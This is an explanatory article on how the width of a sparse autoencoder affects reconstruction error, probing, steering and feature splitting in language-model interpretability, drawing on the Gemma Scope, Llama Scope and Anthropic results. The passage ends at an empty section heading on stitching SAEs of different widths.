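# How the width of a sparse autoencoder affects probing and steering

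## Sparse autoencoders, their width, and what they are used for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The width of the SAE is the number of entries in that dictionary, and published widths range from a few hundred to tens of millions. People use the entries mainly to detect a concept inside the model (probing) or to change what the model writes (steering). A wider dictionary might help with both by giving more concepts their own entries, or it might just split the same concepts into finer pieces.

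### Activations and the dictionary

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $x$ here. An activation contains $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 2,304 in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

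Single units inside a model rarely have a simple meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of the text than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can work. A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than $d$ properties, some of their directions must overlap. A reading along one direction then also picks up the properties whose directions overlap with it. If only a few properties are present at a time, this interference is small and rare enough for a nonlinear decoder to suppress. An SAE is meant to recover these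 directions from unlabelled activations.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic design in two equations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation, multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$, a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and adds a second learned offset $b_{\text{enc}}$. The ReLU function then turns every negative number into zero. What remains is $z$, a list of $n$ numbers of which most should be zero. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies $z$ by $W_{\text{dec}}$, with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and restores the offset, which gives $\hat{x}$, the SAE's copy of the activation. The same decoder, written one column at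 a time, is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each of the $n$ hidden units is a latent, and $v_i$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the copy when it is active. A latent need not match any concept that a person could name.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

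The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly training discourages activity. This penalty shrinks all the active values toward zero, not only the superfluous ones. TopK SAEs therefore drop the penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest entries on each token, setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero, and penalise the number of nonzero entries instead of their sum.

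The width is $n$, and the expansion factor is $n/d$, the width divided by the dimension of the activation. Bricken and colleagues covered expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents). Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one token. A TopK SAE fixes L0 at $k$, while in the other designs L0 results from training and depends on $\lambda$. With an L0 of 50, about 0.3% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 are active on a typical token, and about 0.005% in a dictionary of a million. The usual measure of how closely $\hat{x}$ matches $x$ is reconstruction error, the squared distance between them divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation.

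An SAE's nominal width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They also cite an earlier Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own 16-million-latent SAE, they reduced the share of dead latents to 7% by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gets dead latents firing again.

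### Probing

Probing tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from the activations. In k-sparse probing, the standard version for SAEs, the classifier uses only a few latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, runs it as follows.

Take the concept "is in French". The experimenter gathers texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs them through the language model, and encodes the activation at every token with the SAE. Averaging each latent over the tokens of a text gives one list of $n$ numbers per text, $\bar{z}$. For each latent $i$ the experimenter then computes

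$$s_i = \operatorname{mean}(\bar{z}_i \mid \text{French}) - \operatorname{mean}(\bar{z}_i \mid \text{not French})$$

and keeps the $k$ latents with the largest difference. A logistic regression, trained on those $k$ numbers and nothing else, learns to predict the label, and its accuracy on unseen texts is the score. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the $k$ of a TopK SAE.) SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind from five datasets, among them the profession in a biography, the sentiment of a product review and the programming language of a file. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, cut off at 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues try $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on 1, because a person who wants to understand a model would like one latent per concept.

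Gao and colleagues use a similar method, but instead of ranking the latents, they fit a separate single-input classifier to every latent in the dictionary and report the best classifier for each of 61 datasets.

In both versions, the SAE is trained without the labels, so a high score means that one or a few of its latents happen to line up with the concept. It does not mean that the language model uses those latents.

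### Steering

Steering is an intervention on the running model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the procedure in three steps, following earlier work at Anthropic. Suppose that latent $f$ seems to stand for baseball. The first step records what the SAE fails to copy:

$$e = x - \hat{x}(z)$$

The second clamps the latent: it replaces $z_f$ with a chosen value $\alpha$ and leaves every other entry of $z$ as it was. In the third step the decoder turns the edited list $z_{\text{int}}$ back into an activation, the error goes back on top, and the model carries on from there:

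$$\hat{x}_{\text{int}} = \hat{x}(z_{\text{int}}) + e$$

Jørgensen and Hansen apply this at every token, with values of $\alpha$ from 100 to 575. To suppress a concept, an experimenter can clamp its latent to a negative value.

Because the decoder is linear, the three steps collapse into one line:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{int}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,v_f$$

Clamping thus adds the latent's decoder direction $v_f$ to the original activation, scaled to bring the latent up to $\alpha$. A simpler form of steering adds a fixed multiple of $v_f$ at every token. If that multiple is $\alpha$, the two methods give the same result wherever the latent is inactive, which for a sparse latent is nearly all tokens. The formula for clamping does not include the other latents, so a wider SAE steers differently only if it has a different direction $v_f$ or if $f$ activates on different tokens.

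This holds only if the error is added back. Without $e$, the model would receive an imperfect copy of its own activation as well as the edit, and a narrow SAE, with its larger error, would do more damage for reasons unrelated to the chosen latent. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back in several of their tests to keep a large, destabilising term from overwhelming the edit. They leave it out of a test that tries to change one fact about a city or a person without changing the others, because including it often lowered the combined score by about 0.02.

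### The public suites

Few research groups train large SAEs themselves, and most comparisons of width use a few public collections. The table lists the widths available in these collections for the residual stream. All are powers of two, which publications round differently, so 64K and 65K both mean 65,536 latents, 128K and 131K mean 131,072, and 256K and 262K mean 262,144.

| Suite | Language model | Widths at every layer | Further widths at selected layers |
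|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K, 65K | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K (layer 12); 1M (layers 5, 12, 19) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16K, 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K (layer 20); 1M (layers 9, 20, 31) |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K, 256K | 64K, 1M (four layers per model) |
| SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M | none | 4K, 16K, 65K (one middle layer) |

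Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and several versions of each at different levels of sparsity. They trained seven widths at one middle layer of each model, the most in the table. He, Shu and colleagues (*Llama Scope*, 2024) trained 256 SAEs, with two widths (expansion factors of 8 and 32) at each of four positions in all 32 layers. They trained these as TopK SAEs, then replaced the fixed $k$ with a threshold that lets $k$ latents through on average.

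Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs for Gemma 3 models of five sizes. Only the residual-stream SAEs are available with a million latents. The researchers used Matryoshka training, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own, so differences from the earlier suite may come from the training method as much as from the width. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the models, lists widths of 16K, 64K, 256K and 1M at the four selected layers, and generally recommends 64K or 256K.

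### Why the effect of width is hard to isolate

Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that, at equal sparsity, a wider SAE reconstructs activations more accurately, which suggests using the widest one available. But wide SAEs also show feature splitting, where several specific latents replace a general one, and the team could not tell whether this helped or hurt in practice. Ideally, one would test this by comparing SAEs that differ only in width, but public SAEs usually differ in other ways too.

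L0 is the most troublesome of the other differences. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates how much each latent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B affects the model's output, and counts the latents above a fixed threshold. The threshold was set so that 2% of the latents in the 16K dictionary, or 328, would pass. With SAEs matched for L0, the count rose to 1,427 at a width of one million, a little over four times as many. With the "canonical" SAEs from the same suite, whose L0 varies with width, it rose to 28,801, or 88 times as many. Sarkar and Deka attribute the gap to L0, because more latents clear the threshold when more of them fire per token. The canonical results call for some caution, since the paper lists six counts for them against seven for the matched SAEs and describes a dip that does not appear in the six. Even so, the canonical SAEs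 alone would have led to a very different conclusion about width.

Training SAEs of different widths with the same sparsity penalty $\lambda$ does not guarantee the same L0. Gemma Scope matches $\lambda$, not L0, across widths from 16K to 524K, and uses a different range of $\lambda$ for its 1M SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 makes L0 easier to match because its loss penalises the distance from a target L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores change strongly with sparsity, and advise comparing SAEs across a range of L0 values, from about 20 to 200.

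The amount of training data also complicates comparisons between widths. Gemma Scope's 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, its 1M SAEs on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion, so differences between its widths may partly come from longer training. SAEBench removes this difference by training every width on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, but this may leave the widest SAEs undertrained, because wider SAEs need more data to finish training. Gao and colleagues estimate that, for the small model GPT-2, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the width. If the same rule held for Gemma, going from 16K to 1M would take about twelve times as many tokens, but Gemma Scope used four times as many.

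A difference between SAEs of different widths may also be due to chance, because two SAEs of the same width that start from different random seeds do not learn the same dictionary. Shi and colleagues include this instability among the known failures of the method. A fair test would train several SAEs per width and compare the gap between widths with the spread within each. The suites rarely include enough seeds for this test. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0.

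*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) comes closer to a clean comparison of widths. One check on Llama 3.1 8B replaces 32K Llama Scope SAEs with 128K ones while keeping the model, layers, texts, intervention and scoring fixed. The paper describes this as a robustness check, not a full causal isolation.

Reconstruction error, which every suite reports, doesn't settle the matter either. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger $n$ loosens the SAE's bottleneck, which makes a lower error easier to reach whatever the latents are like. An infinitely wide SAE could assign one latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but its dictionary would have no structure.

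## How reconstruction error falls as width grows

At a fixed number of active latents, a wider SAE usually reconstructs activations more accurately, but each doubling of width helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4, error falls as a power law toward a nonzero minimum. In later work on Google's Gemma models, error fell at different rates in different layers, and part of it barely changed with width.

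### The joint law for width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, with different widths $n$ and different numbers of active latents $k$. One formula fits the errors of the SAEs that they trained to convergence:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(a + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

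$L$ is the reconstruction error. In the first exponential, the fitted value of $a$ is $-0.50$, and the coefficients of $\ln k$, of $\ln n$ and of their product are $0.26$, $-0.017$ and $-0.042$. In the second, $\zeta$ is $-1.32$ and $\eta$ is $-0.085$. Putting these values in and rearranging gives a form that is easier to read:

$$L(n,k) = \underbrace{0.61\; k^{0.26}\; n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)}}_{\text{shrinks with width}} + \underbrace{0.27\; k^{-0.085}}_{\text{floor}}$$

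The exponent on $n$ sets how fast the shrinking term falls. It grows with $k$, from 0.16 at $k = 32$ to 0.22 at $k = 128$, so extra width helps more when more latents can be active at once. The factor $k^{0.26}$ raises the shrinking term as $k$ grows, but in any dictionary of more than about 500 latents the change in the exponent outweighs it, so raising $k$ lowers the term overall. The floor does not depend on $n$, so according to the law this much error would remain at any width. It depends only weakly on $k$, falling from 0.20 at $k = 32$ to 0.16 at $k = 512$.

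For $k = 32$, the law reduces to $L = 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$. At a width of $n = 2^{14}$, $n^{-0.163}$ is 0.206, so the term that shrinks with width is 0.31 and $L$ is 0.51. The other rows come from the same calculation for three wider dictionaries.

| Width | Shrinking term | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{14}$ (16,384) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| $2^{17}$ (131,072) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
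| $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each doubling of width removes about 11% of the error above the floor, so halving that error takes about 70 times as many latents. From the top row to the bottom, the number of latents grows by a factor of 1,024 and the total error falls by 41%. The floor makes up two-thirds of the remaining error. The last two rows are probably extrapolations, since the plot of the joint law centres on widths of tens to hundreds of thousands, and Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence.

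Increasing the number of active latents, $k$, reduces reconstruction error much more than increasing width by the same factor. At a width of 131,072, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.34. With $k$ held at 32, the same improvement would take a dictionary almost 19 times as wide. A modest difference in L0 between two SAEs can therefore cancel out the effect of a large difference in width, or be mistaken for it.

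These constants do not carry over to other language models or SAE designs. With $k$ fixed at 32, SAEs trained on larger language models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly with width. At an L0 of 128, error falls faster with width in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs. The law also holds only while $k$ is far below the dimension of the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends depart from the law at $k = 512$. At that value, the SAE learns many latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and increasing the width changes the error much less.

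The remaining error substantially worsens the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, the share of the damage from setting the activations to zero that the SAE avoids. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well on the common measure.

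### Training to convergence or to a compute budget

The joint law describes SAEs trained to convergence. Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its error settled to within a small tolerance, which gives the best reconstruction their method can reach at that width without a limit on compute. Wider SAEs need more tokens to converge.

The alternative is to fix the amount of compute and look for the lowest error it can buy, whether or not the SAE has converged. Developers of language models plan their training runs this way. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

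$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. One ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute gives an error of about 0.31, and a hundred times as much gives about 0.24. Each tenfold increase removes about 18% of the part above the constant. The smallest SAEs do not follow the trend.

Gao and colleagues call this second approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Lower loss gives a language model's users the better predictions they want, but an SAE's users want its latents and don't need the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, since they already have the original activation. In practice, Gao and colleagues suggest training for some number of tokens between the two extremes.

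The two fits also give different floors. The constant in $L(C)$ should match the floor in the joint law, because with unlimited compute one could train an enormous SAE to convergence. But the constant is 0.09, while the joint law's floor is still 0.16 at $k = 512$. Both numbers are extrapolated well beyond the data, and the gap between them fairly indicates the uncertainty in any estimate of the floor.

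### What the floor might consist of

Gao and colleagues did not expect reconstruction error to have a floor. Language modelling loss has one because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, but an SAE is given the activation it has to copy, and a large enough one could copy it exactly. They kept the constant that represents the floor because their formula fits substantially worse without it.

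Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that error on the less structured components falls more slowly. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. Error on the noise fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for real GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Doubling the width thus removed about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% of the error on real activations. Error on a noisy component would therefore look constant at any width people can train, even though it would still be falling very slowly. The experiment shows that noise could bend the curve this way, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain noise.

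Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the leftover error itself. They used the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs and about 247,000 activations, and split the error on each activation into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

$B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation $x$ by linear regression (with an offset, omitted here), and $r is the part of the error that the regression misses. Suppose an activation is a sum of many directions and the SAE has learned only some of them. The error then contains the missing directions, which a linear map can partly recover from $x$. Roughly, then, directions that a wider SAE could still learn should appear in the linear error $Bx$, and the nonlinear error $r$ must come from something else.

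Depending on the SAE, the linear map accounts for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. This share shrinks as width grows, as expected if wider dictionaries pick up missing directions. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear error makes up a roughly constant fraction of the activation's variance across all widths. Nearly all the benefit of width in these layers therefore comes from reducing the linear error. At four other layers the nonlinear error falls somewhat with width, but the trend is less certain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs there.

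Wider SAEs also mostly have trouble reconstructing the same tokens as narrower ones, though their errors are a little smaller. Multiplying a smaller SAE's error on each token by a single constant, the same for all tokens, predicts a larger SAE's errors. The predictions are good for every pair of widths that Engels and colleagues tried in layer 20 of the 9B model, but they get worse as the widths move further apart.

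One possible cause is the encoder, which selects an SAE's active latents with a single matrix multiplication and a threshold. It may select badly even when the dictionary contains the right directions. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with a slower, step-by-step search that picks the same number of latents for each activation. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Allowing more active latents does reduce the nonlinear error, but extra width at a fixed L0 does little to reduce it in the middle layers.

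The evidence that the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error left by one 16K SAE. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both gaps are in the expected direction but small, and neither SAE did well. Leaving out the nonlinear error also hurts the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction inside the running model, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

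### Differences between layers

Gao and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 law at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) did the same for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 68 in total, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. They measured error slightly differently, dividing it by the squared length of each activation and leaving out the 5% of tokens with the highest values and the 5% with the lowest.

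Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate an error floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted every layer with a plain power law, $L \propto n^{-s}$, where a larger $s$ means that error falls faster as width grows. At an L0 of 50, $s$ starts high near the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through, and drops again in the last few layers. At three layers of the 2B model with more widths to compare, $s$ ranges from 0.12 to 0.23, so doubling the width removes 8% to 15% of the error. In the first two layers of the 9B model, however, the 128K SAE had a higher error than the 16K one at this L0.

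The peak value of $s$ is within about 0.03 of 0.181, the exponent that the GPT-4 law gives for $k = 50$ at the same relative depth. The two values are not directly comparable, because the GPT-4 formula includes an error floor and the Gemma formula does not. Fitting a power law without a floor to the GPT-4 formula between 16K and 131K latents would give an exponent of only about 0.10, which is further from the Gemma value.

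Leaving the error floor out of the fit lowers the exponent a great deal. When Zaher and colleagues refitted the same three layers of the 2B model with a floor, the exponents rose to between 0.38 and 0.40. On this reading, each doubling of width cuts the error above the floor by 23 to 24% in all three layers, and width seems to help least in the layers with the highest floors. A floor would limit very wide dictionaries more than a slow power law would, because under a power law without a floor, error would keep falling toward zero as width grows.

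#### Dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues trace these differences to the shape of the surface on which a layer's activations lie, which they describe mainly by its intrinsic dimension and its curvature. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, which can be far smaller than the number of entries in the vector. It is about 15 to 26 at the layers with enough widths to estimate a floor. The curvature is how much the surface bends away from a flat approximation. They estimate it by fitting a flat sheet to each activation's neighbours and comparing how much of the variation the sheet misses among the nearest 200 with how much it misses among the nearest 30.

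Both properties matter because an SAE builds its reconstructions from flat pieces. With a given set of $k$ latents active, its reconstructions lie in a flat region of at most $k$ dimensions. A curved surface departs from a flat approximation in proportion to its curvature times the square of the distance from the point where they touch. To follow the bend as well, an SAE would need up to $m + m(m+1)/2$ directions for an $m$-dimensional surface. For $m = 15$ that is 135, well above the 50 latents active on a typical token in these comparisons.

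Curvature alone explains 98% of the variation in $s$ across the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. These figures overstate the evidence for the theory, because curvature, dimension and $s$ all change smoothly with depth, and any two smooth curves over a few dozen layers are likely to correlate. A harder test fits the regression without a block of neighbouring layers and the layer on either side of it, then predicts the exponents inside the block. In this test, curvature and dimension together explain 83% of the variance in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best formula based on depth alone explains 18% in the 9B model and does worse than guessing the average in the 2B model. A regression fitted to one model also predicts the other's exponents well.

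In real layers, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could set the two independently. They made each surface by taking a flat patch of 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space and bending it by a chosen amount with a sum of random waves. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on each surface at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for every width.

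Intrinsic dimension alone explains 82% of the variation in how fast error falls with width, while curvature alone explains 9%. Curvature explains more of the variation in the error left at the largest width, 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed 13 perfectly flat surfaces almost without error. These figures exclude surfaces of six or fewer dimensions, where 32 active latents are enough to capture the curvature.

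More dimensions slow the fall in error, and more curvature raises the floor at which it stalls. The Gemma results are consistent with this, since layers with higher curvature and dimension also have higher fitted floors, but only six layers have enough widths for the comparison. Zaher and colleagues also argue that curvature would leave some error even with infinitely many latents. This seems to conflict with the fact that an SAE of unlimited width can copy any activation exactly. As latents become denser, the distance from an activation to the nearest one shrinks, and the error due to curvature should shrink too. In their conclusion, they claim only that width reduces this error slowly at the sizes people can train, and they leave the infinite case open.

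The Gemma results are also somewhat uncertain because the fits with a floor exclude the 9% of data points that break the pattern the formula requires, such as an error that rises with width. Most of the excluded points come from the two largest widths, whose SAEs probably needed more training tokens than they got. Zaher et al. and Engels et al. also use the same Gemma Scope SAEs, so undertrained wide SAEs could make width look less useful in both studies. The artificial surfaces avoid this problem, but they are far simpler than anything inside a language model.

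### Why lower error need not mean better latents

Even with no floor on the error and no limit on compute, driving the error to zero could still leave a useless dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe an example, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent. It works like a lookup table, finding the entry that points the same way as the activation and scaling it to the right length. A French sentence about baseball and a French sentence about tax would use unrelated entries, and no latent would represent French.

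An infinitely wide SAE would have zero reconstruction error even before training, when it has learned nothing about the language model. Gao and colleagues initialize their SAEs with random decoder directions and a matching encoder, and they note that this initialization is already optimal at infinite width.

Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit, but a milder version of the problem can arise at ordinary widths. Take a lookup table with $n$ entries spread evenly over a smooth surface of $m$ dimensions. The gaps between entries are proportional to $n^{-1/m}$, so the squared error falls as $n^{-2/m}$. With 17 dimensions, that is about $n^{-0.12}$, the same exponent as at the slowest of the three Gemma layers described above. A smooth power law would appear whether a dictionary was finding new concepts or covering known ones more densely, so the matching exponent alone does not show that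 the Gemma SAEs are lookup tables. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a model in which an SAE keeps lowering its loss by tiling common curved features with more latents while its discovery of new features lags behind.

Besides measuring reconstruction error, Gao and colleagues scored the latents of their GPT-2 small SAEs on several measures, including a probing test, and the scores generally improved with width. One measure is how much of the model's vocabulary is affected when a single latent is switched off, on the theory that a meaningful unit should have a narrow effect. Switching off a latent changed the predictions for the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the vocabulary, against 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream, and latents in wider SAEs generally had narrower effects. Another measure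 is how well a short pattern of tokens explains each latent. These explanations were also better for wider SAEs, though the method can only capture very simple patterns.

In the same experiments, raising $k$ lowers the reconstruction error and narrows the latents' effects on the output, but it makes the latents harder to explain by token patterns. When $k$ is near the dimension of the activation, the error is lowest but most of the quality measures get worse. Gao and colleagues also found that even with their best methods, many latents, especially in GPT-4, still fired on text with no single clear meaning.

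## What the added latents represent

Researchers have found three kinds of latents among those that a wider dictionary adds. Some represent a concept for which the narrower SAE had no latent. Others divide up a concept that it already covered, which is called feature splitting, and some nearly duplicate another latent in the same dictionary. The proportions depend on the widths researchers compare and on how similar two latents must be to count as the same.

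### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after training SAEs of several widths on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Their main example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents has one latent that fires on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents has three that together cover the same text, and the SAE with 16,384 has many more.

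Of the three, one fires mostly on letters and another on digits. The digit latent predicts nearly the same next tokens as the letter latent, except that it gives much less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer usually merges two digits in a row into one token, so another digit rarely follows a lone one. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responds to a token that encodes six spaces. Its strongest examples contain stretches that decode to readable text, unlike those of the other two. Nobody was looking for these distinctions, and at least the one about digits helps the language model predict text.

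A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose splits in a similar way. In the narrowest dictionary, it makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. At 16,384 latents, a machine-learning version makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Splitting can also help explain latents that seem odd in a narrow dictionary, such as one that fires on every word beginning with the token "P". Wider dictionaries replace it with many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction.

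The splits do not form a neat tree, because latents also merge as width grows. In one of the wider dictionaries, splitting produces over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which lie in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a narrow dictionary gives a coarser summary of each cluster. If so, width would matter less than it seems, because a narrow SAE would represent the same concepts in less detail. Later work on larger models shows that narrow SAEs also omit some concepts.

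### New concepts and how common they are

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three widths on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. Gao and colleagues cited the widest SAE for its many dead latents.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | Latents for San Francisco |
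|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows splitting again, since the eleven latents in the widest SAE are finer versions of one San Francisco latent in the narrowest, the 1M SAE. But the two wider SAEs also have a group of latents about earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the 1M SAE seems related to earthquakes.

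Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts have a latent by giving the model a short phrase naming each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They also counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data.

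Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting one, $f_{50}$, roughly follows

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $n_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that are not dead. The measured values were slightly lower than this in all three SAEs. The rule puts the even chance at about one occurrence per million tokens for the narrowest SAE and one per 12 million for the widest. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive latents. Dead latents made the extra width much less effective here, since 32 times as many latents reached concepts only about 11 times as rare.

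The strongest argument for very wide SAEs is that narrower ones lack latents for many concepts the model knows. Even the 34M SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. However, a concept without its own latent may still be represented in the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for New York state would together identify New York City. A probe or steering experiment limited to one latent could not use such a combination directly.

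The rule rests on only three SAEs, and the test can miss a latent that is not among the five most active. The counts for each name also include other meanings of the word, such as the verb "lead" in the count for the metal. More importantly, the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment cannot show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in Claude's is what matters. If it is the frequency in the SAE's text, adding more text about a rare concept might work as well as adding latents. In a reply to the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one researcher reports that an SAE trained only on chess data learned only chess latents. But the language model had also been fine-tuned on chess, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either.

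### Whether the same latents reappear

A wider SAE may add and refine concepts but still lack some that a narrower SAE represents. The same forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, looks for counterparts in Anthropic's 34M SAE to 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for its 1M SAE. It counts 7 that have a counterpart and 15 that do not. A latent for biological weapons reappears almost unchanged, and one for villainous plots to take over the world has a counterpart for the desire to seize power. There is no match for phishing attacks, for spying on someone without their knowledge, or for the steps in building a nuclear weapon.

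The tally is weak evidence that those latents disappeared. It compares short descriptions in two published lists, and in another reply a commenter points out that the list for the 34M SAE is probably not exhaustive. The commenter gave an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing counterparts with full access to the latents.

Some latents could also be missing by chance rather than because of the SAE's width. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compared SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. When SAEs with 131K latents were trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds.

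### Stitching SAEs of different widths

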